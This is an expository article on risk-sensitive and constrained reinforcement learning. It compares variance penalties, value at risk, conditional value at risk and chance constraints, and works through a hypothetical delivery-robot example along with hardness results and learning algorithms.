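# Risk-sensitive objectives and constraints in reinforcement learning: variance, value at risk, conditional value at risk, and how to explain the choice

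## Rare bad outcomes and the two choices a designer makes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its standard aim is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes this aim to account for how outcomes spread around the average, and in particular how bad the bad ones are. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the average as the aim but sets limits on harm. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of the field, Wang and Chapman (2021) give storm drains, networks of vehicles and cancer treatment as examples of systems where an average alone is a poor guide to safety.

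Both families build on the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under chance. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, from start to end, and the return R is the total reward of that episode:

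$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (the examples below set γ = 1). Chance can affect every step, so the same policy gives different returns in different episodes. The return R is therefore a random variable, and the standard objective, to maximize the mean return E[R], depends on only one feature of its distribution.

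Work on safety often adds a second quantity, the cost C, which sums harm over an episode as the return sums reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) allows a model to have several costs, one for each kind of harm or resource use, each with its own limit.

### A robot with two policies

A hypothetical delivery robot can follow one of two policies, Fast or Steady. Fast returns 120 in 99% of episodes and −1,000 in the remaining 1%, when the robot has an accident. Steady returns 100 in every episode. The mean return of Fast is 0.99 × 120 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 108.8, so an agent that maximises the mean will choose Fast.

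Nothing has gone wrong in training when this happens. In a typical run of 100 deliveries, Fast beats Steady by 20 on 99 of them, a gain of 1,980, and loses to it by 1,100 on the other. Averaging offsets the loss against the gains, so Fast comes out ahead by 880 over the 100 deliveries. It stays ahead until the accident rate reaches about 1.8% or, with the rate held at 1%, until the return from an accident drops to −1,880.

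Fast is the right choice for some operators. If −1,000 covers the full cost of an accident, an operator running 10,000 independent deliveries will earn around 1,088,000 with Fast and 1,000,000 with Steady, and random variation is far too small to close that gap. The operator will also have about 100 accidents with Fast. The reason to look beyond the mean must therefore be harm that does not average out across deliveries. A pedestrian with a broken leg does not benefit from faster deliveries elsewhere in the city, and a firm that loses its licence after its first accident cannot make the remaining deliveries.

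A designer can make the mean favour Steady without any new theory by increasing the accident penalty to −2,000. But the penalty is then a setting to tune rather than an estimate of the damage, and the right value depends on the accident rate. If the rate were 0.1%, the penalty would have to go beyond −19,880 before the mean favoured Steady. Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that tuning such a penalty can take too many resources, and that a value fixed in advance may give either a problem the agent cannot learn or an unsafe policy.

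People also do not rank gambles by their means. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the certain 50. Someone who picks Steady for the robot goes further, giving up an average of 8.8 per delivery to avoid the accidents.

The opposite extreme is to judge each policy by its worst possible outcome. This rules out Fast, and would do so even if accidents happened once in a billion deliveries, because the worst outcome counts the same however unlikely it is. Wang and Chapman place risk-averse methods between these two extremes, and most of the work is choosing a point between them.

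### Which number, and what to do with it

A designer who wants to avoid Fast has two decisions to make. One is which number should summarise the bad outcomes. Five are common:

- the mean cost, E[C];
- the variance of the return, which is the average squared distance from its mean;
- value at risk (VaR), the α-quantile of the return, or in other words the boundary of the worst fraction α of episodes;
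- conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return within that worst fraction;
- the probability of a named bad event, such as an accident.

The other decision is whether to optimise the risk measure or limit it. Optimising it means putting it in the objective, alone or in a weighted sum with the mean return, so that every reduction in harm improves the objective. Limiting it means keeping the mean return as the objective and setting a maximum for the harm. Any policy over the limit is then rejected, however high its mean return, and reducing harm further below the limit does not improve the objective.

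A designer can choose a risk measure separately from deciding whether to use it as the objective or as a constraint. With CVaR, for example, an investor can choose the portfolio with the lowest CVaR of losses, a problem that *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev) made practical to solve. The investor can instead seek the highest expected return among portfolios whose CVaR stays under a ceiling. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) extended the same technique to that problem.

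The usual labels blur the two choices. A 2015 survey by García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning into constrained criteria, worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and a remainder. Later surveys repeat this scheme, including *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). But a method that limits CVaR fits two of these categories, because "constrained" describes how a quantity is used and "risk-sensitive" describes what it measures. Prashanth and Fu (2018) make the distinction clearer in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that a risk measure can enter a problem "either as the objective or as a constraint".

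Researchers have worked on every combination. For variance, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes one method that includes it in the objective and another that limits it. Both are actor-critic algorithms, in which one learned component chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. For VaR, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses it as the objective, while Tangri and Calliess limit it with their Canary algorithm. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises mean return under a CVaR limit on cost.

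| Summary of the harm | Optimised | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the cost subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight | Constrained Markov decision process |
| Variance | Variance-penalised actor-critic | Variance-constrained actor-critic |
| VaR | Highest α-quantile of the return, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* | Canary, by Tangri and Calliess |
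| CVaR | Best average over the worst fraction α of episodes | Highest mean return under a CVaR limit, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* |
| Probability of an event | Highest chance of staying in a safe region | Chance constraint |

The top-left cell is the bigger penalty from the robot example: to subtract a weighted cost from the reward is to change the reward and then maximise the mean as before. The top-right cell is the standard model of safe reinforcement learning. Kushwaha and colleagues trace it to Eitan Altman's book of 1999 and write it as

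$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d,$$

where π is the policy and d is the limit. For the robot, let C be 1 in an episode with an accident and 0 in any other. (The return still includes the −1,000. The cost simply counts accidents separately.) Fast then has a mean cost of 0.01, and a limit of one accident per 500 deliveries, d = 0.002, excludes it.

Some of the rows overlap. When the cost is either 0 or 1, the mean cost is the probability of an accident, so Wang and Chapman classify methods based on the probability of a harmful event as risk-neutral, alongside the ordinary mean. Similarly, Tangri and Calliess point out that "the total cost exceeds 500 in at most 5% of episodes" and "the VaR of the cost at the 5% level is at most 500" are the same limit. VaR and probability are not equivalent in the "optimised" column, because one designer fixes the 5% and minimises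 the threshold while the other fixes the threshold and minimises the percentage, and the two may end up with different policies.

The grid leaves out one old and popular measure, exponential utility, which comes up below with the history.

### Signs and tail levels

For returns, the worst outcomes are in the lower tail. VaR at level α is the α-quantile of the return and CVaR is the average return below it, so a designer wants both to be high. For costs, the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. VaR is then the (1 − α)-quantile and CVaR is the average cost above it, so a designer wants both to be low. In both cases, α = 5% refers to the worst 5% of outcomes.

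Published papers differ in their notation and in whether they work with returns or costs. *R2L* (2025) works with returns and the lower tail, but writes τ for the tail level. Tangri and Calliess work with costs and write ε. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz start from a reward but report its CVaR as a loss, with the sign flipped. Prashanth and Fu use α for the limit in the constraint, not for a tail level. Many authors write 1−α where others write α, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses α for the worst fraction in its first formula for CVaR and 1−α in its second.

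Misreading the convention can lead an engineer to deploy the wrong policy. Suppose a specification for the robot asks for the policy with the best "CVaR at level 0.95". If the writer meant the average over the worst 5% of episodes, Fast scores −104, because those episodes include one accident for every four ordinary deliveries, and Steady is better, at 100. An engineer who takes 0.95 to be the fraction of worst outcomes will average over the worst 95% of episodes, get about 108.2 for Fast, and deploy it. The −104 would appear as +104 in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's sign convention, and someone expecting returns could easily mistake that for a good score.

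All five measures describe randomness in outcomes when the odds are known. The designer knows that Fast has an accident in 1% of episodes, but not which ones. Not knowing whether the rate is 1% or 2% is a separate problem, uncertainty about the environment. It matters here because at 2% Steady is better even by the mean. Kushwaha and colleagues assign that problem to robust reinforcement learning, which is designed to handle errors in the model or hostile disturbances.

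### Where the measures came from

Richard Bellman gave the first formulations of Markov decision processes in the 1950s, with the mean as the objective. Harry Markowitz proposed weighing mean against variance for investments in 1952. The two ideas met in 1972, when Howard and Matheson published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit with founding the field and giving it its name. Its objective was neither a plain mean nor a variance penalty but an exponential utility, which for returns takes the form

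$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln E\!\left[e^{-\beta R}\right] \;\approx\; E[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. The left-hand side has an advantage for computation. A planner can optimise it by working backwards one step at a time, much as with the mean, and most other risk measures do not allow this so easily. People tend to explain it by the right-hand side, as a price on variance, but the approximation holds only when β is small enough, and "small enough" can be very small when disasters are rare. With β = 0.001 the exact formula values Fast at 99.6, just below Steady's 100. The approximation gives 102.6, just above. Wang and Chapman had seen no paper that worked out the size of this error for an autonomous system. They still rank exponential utility as the most common risk measure in research on such systems, with CVaR second.

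The axioms for risk measures came from finance. In the abstract of a talk, *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath wrote that VaR was the principal tool for measuring financial risk by the late 1990s. He objected that its use could discourage diversification and that a firm could not divide a VaR limit among its activities. He and three co-authors set out four properties that a sound measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent" in a paper also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). CVaR has all four, while VaR and the variance penalty each fail at least one. Rockafellar and Uryasev's method for optimising CVaR came soon afterwards.

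Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt these ideas. Matthias Heger introduced several risk measures to machine learning in 1994, and a learning algorithm for exponential utility followed in 2002, but most of the work came after 2010. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists studies of CVaR as an objective from 2011 and 2015, of variance from 2012, and of CVaR as a constraint from 2018. Prashanth and Fu describe two research communities that had worked mostly apart, which may partly explain the delay. Control theorists studied risk in models with known probabilities, while computer scientists studied how to learn from samples when the probabilities were unknown.

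## Penalising variance

Markowitz's proposal for investments carries over directly to reinforcement learning: keep the mean return and subtract a price for its spread. The objective becomes

$$E[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = E\big[(R - E[R])^2\big] = E[R^2] - (E[R])^2,$$

where the designer picks the weight λ, and λ = 0 gives back the ordinary mean.

For the delivery robot, Steady has zero variance. Fast's two possible returns differ by 1,120, so its variance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1,120², or about 12,419. Fast's mean return is 8.8 higher, so Steady scores higher under the penalised objective once λ exceeds 8.8 / 12,419, about 0.0007. The penalty therefore does what the designer wanted, and a tiny weight is enough because variance squares the accident's large deviation from the mean.

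### A better policy with a lower score

A third policy for the robot, Variable, returns 100 or 140 with equal probability. It never does worse than Steady and does better half the time. Its mean is 120 and its variance is 400, so it scores 120 − 400λ, which is lower than Steady's 100 whenever λ is above 0.05. This violates monotonicity, one of the four coherence axioms, which requires that a policy whose return is never lower than another's should not score lower.

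For any positive λ, the penalty can rank a policy below Steady even though that policy never returns less. This holds even for λ = 0.001, which rejects Fast and keeps Variable by a wide margin. A policy that returns 100 or 100 + 2d with equal chance has a mean d higher than Steady's and a variance of d², so it scores lower than Steady whenever d is greater than 1/λ. At λ = 0.001, an even chance of 100 or 2,200 scores 47.5, while a certain 100 scores 100.

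Over many steps, this defect can lead an agent to throw reward away. Suppose the agent has already earned w in an unusually lucky episode, and the mean over all episodes is μ. If such an episode has a small probability p, an extra reward x in it raises the mean by px and the variance by about px(2(w − μ) + x). Once w is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, any further reward lowers the score. At λ = 0.001, the agent starts avoiding reward when it is 500 above the mean.

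Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, proved a general version for problems with non-negative rewards. Once the accumulated reward exceeds a bound computable in advance, an optimal policy must minimise the reward still to come. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had already warned that a decision maker might seek losses after a good start.

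The weight λ is also awkward to set. Variance is in squared units of reward, so λ is in units of one over reward, and rescaling the rewards changes how strongly a given λ penalises variance. With λ = 0.0005, Fast scores 102.6 and beats Steady. If every reward is multiplied by ten and λ stays the same, Fast scores about 467 and Steady scores 1,000, so the choice flips even though the problem is the same.

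### Why variance is hard to plan for

The mean return is a sum of mean rewards, so a planner can maximise it by working backwards, finding the best action in each state for the last step, then for the step before, and so on. This method fails for two reasons when the objective includes variance.

One difficulty with penalising variance is the term E[R²], where R is the total reward, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. In an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the first step pays 0 or 1 at random and the second pays 0 or 1 as the agent chooses. To get zero variance, the agent must take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. This means turning down an available reward half the time. The right action depends on the reward so far, even though the state is the same in both cases. A planner can handle this by adding the reward so far to the state.

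The other term is (E[R])², and extra memory does not help with it because E[R] averages over every way the episode could have gone, including those that did not happen. A choice in one branch changes the mean, and therefore how far the outcomes in all the other branches lie from it, so the planner can no longer choose the action in each state separately.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed how hard the resulting problem is. They considered processes with a fixed number of steps, known probabilities and finitely many states, actions and rewards, and asked a yes-or-no question: is there a policy with mean return at least m and variance at most v? They proved two results:

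- The question is NP-hard if the policy can use the time, the state and the reward so far, or the entire history, with or without randomisation. No algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.
- It is strongly NP-hard if the policy can use only the time and the state, again with or without randomisation. "Strongly" means that it stays hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small.

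The short proof of the first result uses a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For any such list, we can build a process that ends at once with return 0 half the time and otherwise passes through one state per number, where the agent adds that number to the return or subtracts it. The variance is zero exactly when the additions and subtractions cancel, which means the agent has found an equal split. Even deciding whether the variance can be zero is therefore NP-hard.

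These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out approximation. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also gave an algorithm that approximates the trade-off between mean and variance to any chosen accuracy, in time that grows with the size of the largest reward. Their theorems concern a limit on variance. For a variance penalty, Piribauer and colleagues showed that deciding whether some policy scores at least a given value is EXPTIME-hard when episodes have no fixed length, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm outright. The difficulty is in searching over policies, since evaluating a given policy is comparatively easy.

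One advantage of the penalty over the limit is that some optimal policy never randomises, as Piribauer and colleagues proved. Under a limit, randomising can help. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 for certain and another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. A variance limit of ½ rules out always taking the second action, but an agent can take it with probability ¼ and stay within the limit.

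### Learning from episodes

A learning agent does not know the probabilities and has to estimate everything from episodes. Policy-gradient methods do this by nudging the policy's parameters after each episode. Let g be the direction that makes the actions of that episode more likely. Averaged over episodes, Rg points towards a higher mean return and R²g towards a higher mean square. The gradient of the variance is then

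$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}(R) = E[R^2 g] - 2\,E[R]\,E[R g].$$

The last term is a product of two averages, so estimating both from the same episode introduces bias. The estimate of the variance gradient becomes R²g − 2R·Rg = −R²g, which points towards a lower mean square. An agent that subtracts this estimate as a penalty will therefore push the mean square up. To avoid the bias, the agent needs two independent episodes from the same policy, one for each factor. This requirement, known as the double-sampling problem, doubles the number of episodes to run in a simulator and may be impractical on a physical system.

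Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor got around it in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) with two learning speeds. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a running estimate m of the mean return and updates it quickly, while the policy parameters θ change slowly:

$$m \leftarrow m + a\,(R - m), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + b\,\big[R - \lambda(R^2 - 2mR)\big]\,g, \qquad b \ll a.$$

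Because the policy barely moves while m catches up, m is close to the current mean and can stand in for the second episode.

Actor-critic versions keep separate estimates of the mean V(s) and the mean square M(s) of the return from each state s. The mean square satisfies the recursion M(s) = E[r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′)], where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013) added convergence guarantees for discounted returns. Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced M with a direct estimate of the variance, which required a second critic and a third learning rate.

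None of this helps an agent that has not yet seen an accident. There is a 37% chance that 100 episodes of Fast include no accident, in which case the estimated variance and the penalty are both zero. When an accident happens, it contributes 1,000,000 to the running estimate of the mean square, compared with 14,400 for an ordinary episode, so the estimate jumps.

### An exact planner and a simpler learner

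Two recent algorithms attack different parts of the difficulty. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, assume known probabilities and go after the squared mean. They start from the fact that the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number y, and that the minimum is at y = E[R]. So

$$\max_\pi \big\{E[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\big\} = \max_y \max_\pi E\big[R - \lambda (R - y)^2\big].$$

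Fixing y removes the squared mean from the objective. The planner adds one number to the state, y minus the reward so far, and subtracts λ times the square of its final value from the return. It then plans backwards from the last step as usual, sets y to the mean return of the resulting policy, and repeats. Each round improves the objective until the planner reaches a local optimum, after finitely many rounds.

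A local optimum can be poor. Suppose λ = 0.05, the planner starts from Steady, and another policy returns 200 every time. With y = 100, the other policy scores 200 − 0.05 × (200 − 100)² = −300 and Steady scores 100, so the planner keeps Steady. The other policy is better, since it returns twice as much and both have zero variance, but its return is too far from the current y. Restarting from several different policies is a sensible precaution. Xia and Yu give a condition that guarantees the global optimum, and multi-period portfolio selection satisfies it. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolios and queueing control, and local optima for inventory management.

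*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* proposes replacing the second critic with either of two measures that take little computation. "Random scaling" tracks how far each value estimate deviates from its running average during training. "Bootstrapping" keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much they differ. The penalty is either measure, capped at a maximum.

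In a 12 × 12 grid with a patch of noisy rewards in the middle, random scaling cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, or 83%, with a similar mean. In a continuous version of the task, it cut the variance by 40–50%. This test is favourable to any variance penalty because the noise in the patch averages to zero, so the agent loses little expected return by walking around it.

The harder test was the manufacture of superconducting wire, where the agent adjusts a heater to keep the wire's critical current (the most it can carry without loss) high and steady. The results for random scaling were:

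| Penalty weight | Mean critical current (A) | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

With a penalty weight of 0.01, the standard deviation fell by 63% for the return and by 74% for the current late in an episode, from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, but the mean current also fell by 6.3%. At a weight of 1, the spread grew again, which the paper attributes to the penalty outweighing the reward.

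The last column matters more to anyone worried about disasters, and it shows that even here, lower variance did not always mean a better tail. A weight of 0.001 cut the standard deviation by a quarter but did not change the worst 10% of returns. Those returns were highest with a weight of 1, where the standard deviation was well above its minimum.

These results call for caution because the agent trained and ran in a simulator and never controlled the production line. The researchers fitted the simulator to 58,240 factory measurements and added noise by formula. Also, neither replacement measures the variance of the return. A value estimate can fluctuate because the rewards are random or because the agent is still learning, and copies of a table disagree mostly when data are scarce. The convergence proof requires only a bounded penalty, and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*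 acknowledges that the resulting policy may differ from the one that penalising the true variance would give. The penalty weights are not comparable between methods. At a weight of 0.01, bootstrapping made the wire returns more variable than they were without a penalty (5.55 against 4.48).

### Replacing the variance

Other researchers have kept the form "mean minus λ times spread" and changed the measure of spread. Bisi and colleagues (2020) penalise the variance of the reward at each step, which has a recursion much like the mean's and so avoids most of the planning difficulty. Over T steps, the variance of the return is at most T² times the per-step variance, so keeping the per-step variance low also limits the variance of the return. But the per-step variance can be high even when the return never varies. A robot that always receives nothing for nine steps and 100 for a delivery on the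 tenth has a per-step variance of 900, while one that always receives 10 at every step has the same return and a per-step variance of zero. Per-step variance therefore suits tasks where the rewards themselves should be smooth, but it can overstate the risk when the reward comes at the end.

Penalising only outcomes below the mean still punishes good luck. Semivariance, which Markowitz also proposed, is the average squared shortfall from the mean. Variable has a semivariance of 200 and still loses to Steady once λ exceeds 0.1, because the 140s raise the mean to 120 and so make the 100s count as shortfalls. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, found the same flaw in problems with many steps: for every λ there is a problem where the optimal policy throws reward away after a good start.

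The semideviation, the square root of the semivariance, is in the same units as the reward, so rescaling the reward no longer changes the effect of λ. Penalising it also restores monotonicity for λ up to 1. Suppose a change adds some amount D ≥ 0 to the return. The mean rises by E[D], and no episode's shortfall below the mean can grow by more than that, so the semideviation can't either. The penalty therefore rises by at most λE[D], which is no more than the gain in the mean.

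The same argument works for the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. Half of that distance is shortfall, so the safe range is λ up to ½. Baier and colleagues proved that within this range an optimal policy can always keep collecting reward after a good start, and that the range cannot be wider.

Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between the returns of two independent episodes. The mean return minus the Gini deviation is the average return of the worse of two such episodes. Improving a policy cannot lower that average, which is why λ up to 1 is safe. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, describes the 2023 gradient estimate as biased.

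Baier and colleagues also studied a simpler idea, a penalty on the shortfall below a threshold that the designer fixes in advance. Here is how all of these treat the robot's policies, with the threshold at 100:

| Measure of spread | Fast drops below Steady when λ exceeds | Variable drops below Steady when λ exceeds | Monotone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0007 | 0.05 | no λ above 0 |
| Semivariance | 0.0007 | 0.1 | no λ above 0 |
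| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 1 | no λ above 0 |
| Semideviation | 0.08 | 1.41 | λ up to 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.40 | 1 | λ up to ½ |
| Gini deviation | 0.79 | 2 | λ up to 1 |
| Average shortfall below 100 | 0.80 | never | every λ |

Keeping λ within its safe range also limits how risk-averse the objective can be. If Fast had accidents in only 0.1% of episodes, a penalty on the mean absolute deviation or the Gini deviation would not rule it out at any λ in the safe range. A penalty on the semideviation would still rule it out at λ = 0.54, because squaring gives a rare, large loss more weight.

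Not all of the alternatives to variance make planning easier. The best policy under the mean absolute deviation may have to randomise, and the method of Baier and colleagues solves an optimisation problem that can be exponentially larger than the original process. Using a fixed threshold takes much less computation, with a running time that depends on the size of the rewards, and does not require randomising, because the reference point no longer changes with the policy. But a fixed threshold requires someone to decide what counts as a bad return.

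*An Alternative to Variance* calls the Gini deviation a coherent measure of *variability* and CVaR a coherent measure of *risk*. "Coherent" refers to a different list of axioms in each case, and only the list for risk includes monotonicity. A penalty based on a coherent measure of variability can therefore still rank Variable below Steady, as the table shows for λ above 2.

### Where variance is a sensible target

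Penalising variance suits tasks where a deviation in either direction is bad. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants a lot of material on each part but also wants the parts to be alike. Wire manufacture is similar, since an uneven current means that less of the tape meets its specification. Smooth tracking is another example, because a controller following a reference path errs as much by overshooting as by falling short.

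Penalising variance is also defensible when returns are close to normally distributed, as they often are when each return is the sum of many small, independent rewards. The mean and variance then describe the whole distribution, and the penalty matches exponential utility exactly. The Variable problem disappears too, because when two normal distributions have different variances, neither is better at every level. Rare disasters break the assumption of normality, so the penalty is least reliable in the cases that usually prompt a designer to consider it.

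Even in a tracking task, variance may not be the best penalty, because a policy that misses the reference by the same amount every time has zero variance. If the designer knows the target value, the natural penalty is the squared distance from it. This is the inner problem of Xia and Yu with y permanently fixed, and a planner can solve it by working backwards because the objective contains no squared mean.

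## Optimising value at risk

A quantile does not penalise good luck in the way that variance does. Value at risk at level α is the highest return that a policy falls short of in at most a fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \max\{z : P(R < z) \le \alpha\}.$$

For a return with a smooth distribution, this is the point with exactly α of the probability below it. A distribution with jumps may have no such point, or an interval of them. The policy Fast returns −1,000 with probability 1% and 120 with probability 99%. At α = 1%, every number between the two separates the worst 1% of episodes from the rest, so any of them could serve as the 1% quantile. The formula gives the top of the interval, 120. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Taking the bottom of the interval instead gives −1,000 for the same policy at the same level.

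### The size of the accident makes no difference

At α = 5%, Fast has a VaR of 120 and Steady has a VaR of 100, so a designer who adopts VaR to avoid Fast will still choose it. Fast has the higher VaR because accidents make up only the worst 1% of its episodes, so the 5% quantile lies among the ordinary ones.

If the accident gives −10,000 instead of −1,000, Fast's mean return drops from 108.8 to 18.8, and even an agent that maximises the mean will switch to Steady. Fast's VaR is still 120, so an agent that maximises VaR still chooses Fast, which makes VaR a less cautious objective than the mean in this case.

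The ranking flips once α is below the accident rate. At α = 0.9%, Fast scores −1,000, which is 1,100 less than Steady. At this α, raising the accident rate from 0.8% to 1% changes which policy is chosen, but raising it from 1% to 10% has no further effect. If a designer sets α close to the true accident rate, a small error in estimating that rate can reverse the choice of policy.

An agent that optimises VaR can also gain by making its worst episodes worse. Suppose another policy, Reckless, returns 125 in 96% of episodes and −10,000 in the other 4%. Its mean return is −280, yet its VaR at the 5% level is 125, the highest of the three. An agent that switches to Reckless accepts more frequent and more severe accidents for 5 extra points on ordinary deliveries, and its VaR improves. For this reason, Luo and Delage (2026) warn in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that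 optimising a single quantile may not penalise catastrophes enough.

VaR satisfies monotonicity, which the variance penalty violates. Variable, which returns 100 or 140, loses to Steady under the variance penalty but ties with it under VaR at α = 5%. The tie is still a little unsatisfying, since Variable is plainly better.

### Two acceptable robots and an unacceptable pair

VaR fails a different coherence axiom, subadditivity, which requires the risk of a combination to be no greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. For returns, the axiom requires the VaR of a total to be at least the sum of the separate VaRs.

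Take two Fast robots whose accidents are independent, and set α = 1.5%. Each robot has a VaR of 120, since its accident rate of 1% is below α. Their combined return has three possible values:

| Accidents | Combined return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 98.01% |
| One | −880 | 1.98% |
| Two | −2,000 | 0.01% |

The chance of at least one accident is 1.99%, which is above α, so the pair has a VaR of −880. Subadditivity would require the pair's VaR to be at least 240. If a manager approves each robot whose VaR is above 100, both robots pass, even though their combined VaR is far below zero.

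With a higher α, the same problem appears in larger fleets. At α = 5%, five Fast robots have a 4.9% chance of an accident and a VaR of 600, five times 120. A sixth robot raises the chance to 5.9%, above α, and the fleet's VaR drops to −400.

The example also shows why Heath objected that VaR could discourage diversification. Suppose the operator can replace the two robots with a single one that carries twice the load and returns 240 in 99% of episodes and −2,000 in the remaining 1%. The mean is the same as for the pair, 217.6, and a loss of 2,000 is a hundred times as likely. But the VaR at the 1.5% level is 240 rather than −880, so an operator who maximises VaR will choose the single robot.

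These problems don't arise when the returns are jointly normal and α is below 50%. VaR is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (1.645 at the 5% level), and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. As with variance, the problems come from rare, large losses.

### A limit on VaR is a limit on a probability

For a cost Z, VaR is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

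$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

As z rises, P(Z > z) can only fall or stay the same. If one threshold satisfies P(Z > z) ≤ α, then every higher threshold does too. The thresholds that satisfy the condition therefore start at VaR, the smallest of them, and continue upwards without a gap. This proves the equivalence that Tangri and Calliess point out:

$$P(Z > z) \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le z.$$

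For returns, the matching statement is that P(R < r) ≤ α holds exactly when the VaR of R is at least r.

Because of this equivalence, a chance constraint, like a constraint on VaR, limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold but not by how much. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) presents chance constraints as a response to the weakness of expected cost as a guide to safety.

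The equivalence also suggests a way to optimise VaR. The planner picks a target return r, finds the policy with the smallest chance of missing it, and compares that chance with α. If the chance is at most α, the best attainable VaR is at least r, so the planner raises the target. Otherwise it lowers the target. If returns are whole numbers between −1,000 and 140, halving the range each time finds the best VaR in at most 11 rounds. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) reduces the problem to a sequence of such rounds, each maximising the mean of a reward that is 1 if the episode reaches the target and 0 otherwise. As with variance, the planner has to include the reward so far in the state.

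### Quantile Q-learning

*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) gave the planning problem its name and solved it for known probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate the quantile from episodes instead. A simple method keeps a running estimate q and updates it after every episode:

$$q \leftarrow q + b\,\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}\big),$$

where b is a small step size and the indicator **1**{R ≤ q} is 1 if the return was at or below q and 0 otherwise. At α = 5%, a return above q raises the estimate by 0.05b, and any other return lowers it by 0.95b. These movements balance when one return in 20 falls below q. An accident lowers the estimate by the same 0.95b whether it costs 1,000 or 10,000.

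Hau and colleagues built this kind of update into Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of values for each action in each state. Their table also has an entry for each risk level, so q(s, α, a) estimates the best α-quantile of the return that the agent can get after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to the next state's value at each risk level, and moves the entry up or down depending on whether these sums are above or below it. It uses every level because the quantiles together describe the whole distribution of the return from the next state.

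Jumps cause a difficulty here too. When a whole interval of numbers could serve as the quantile, the estimate can keep moving within it, so Hau and colleagues smoothed the update to give it a single fixed point. They then proved that the table converges, and describe the algorithm as the first to optimise VaR with such a guarantee and without a model of the environment. The algorithm uses a recursion over risk levels. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) had shown in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this recursion is exact for VaR, although the popular version for CVaR is not.

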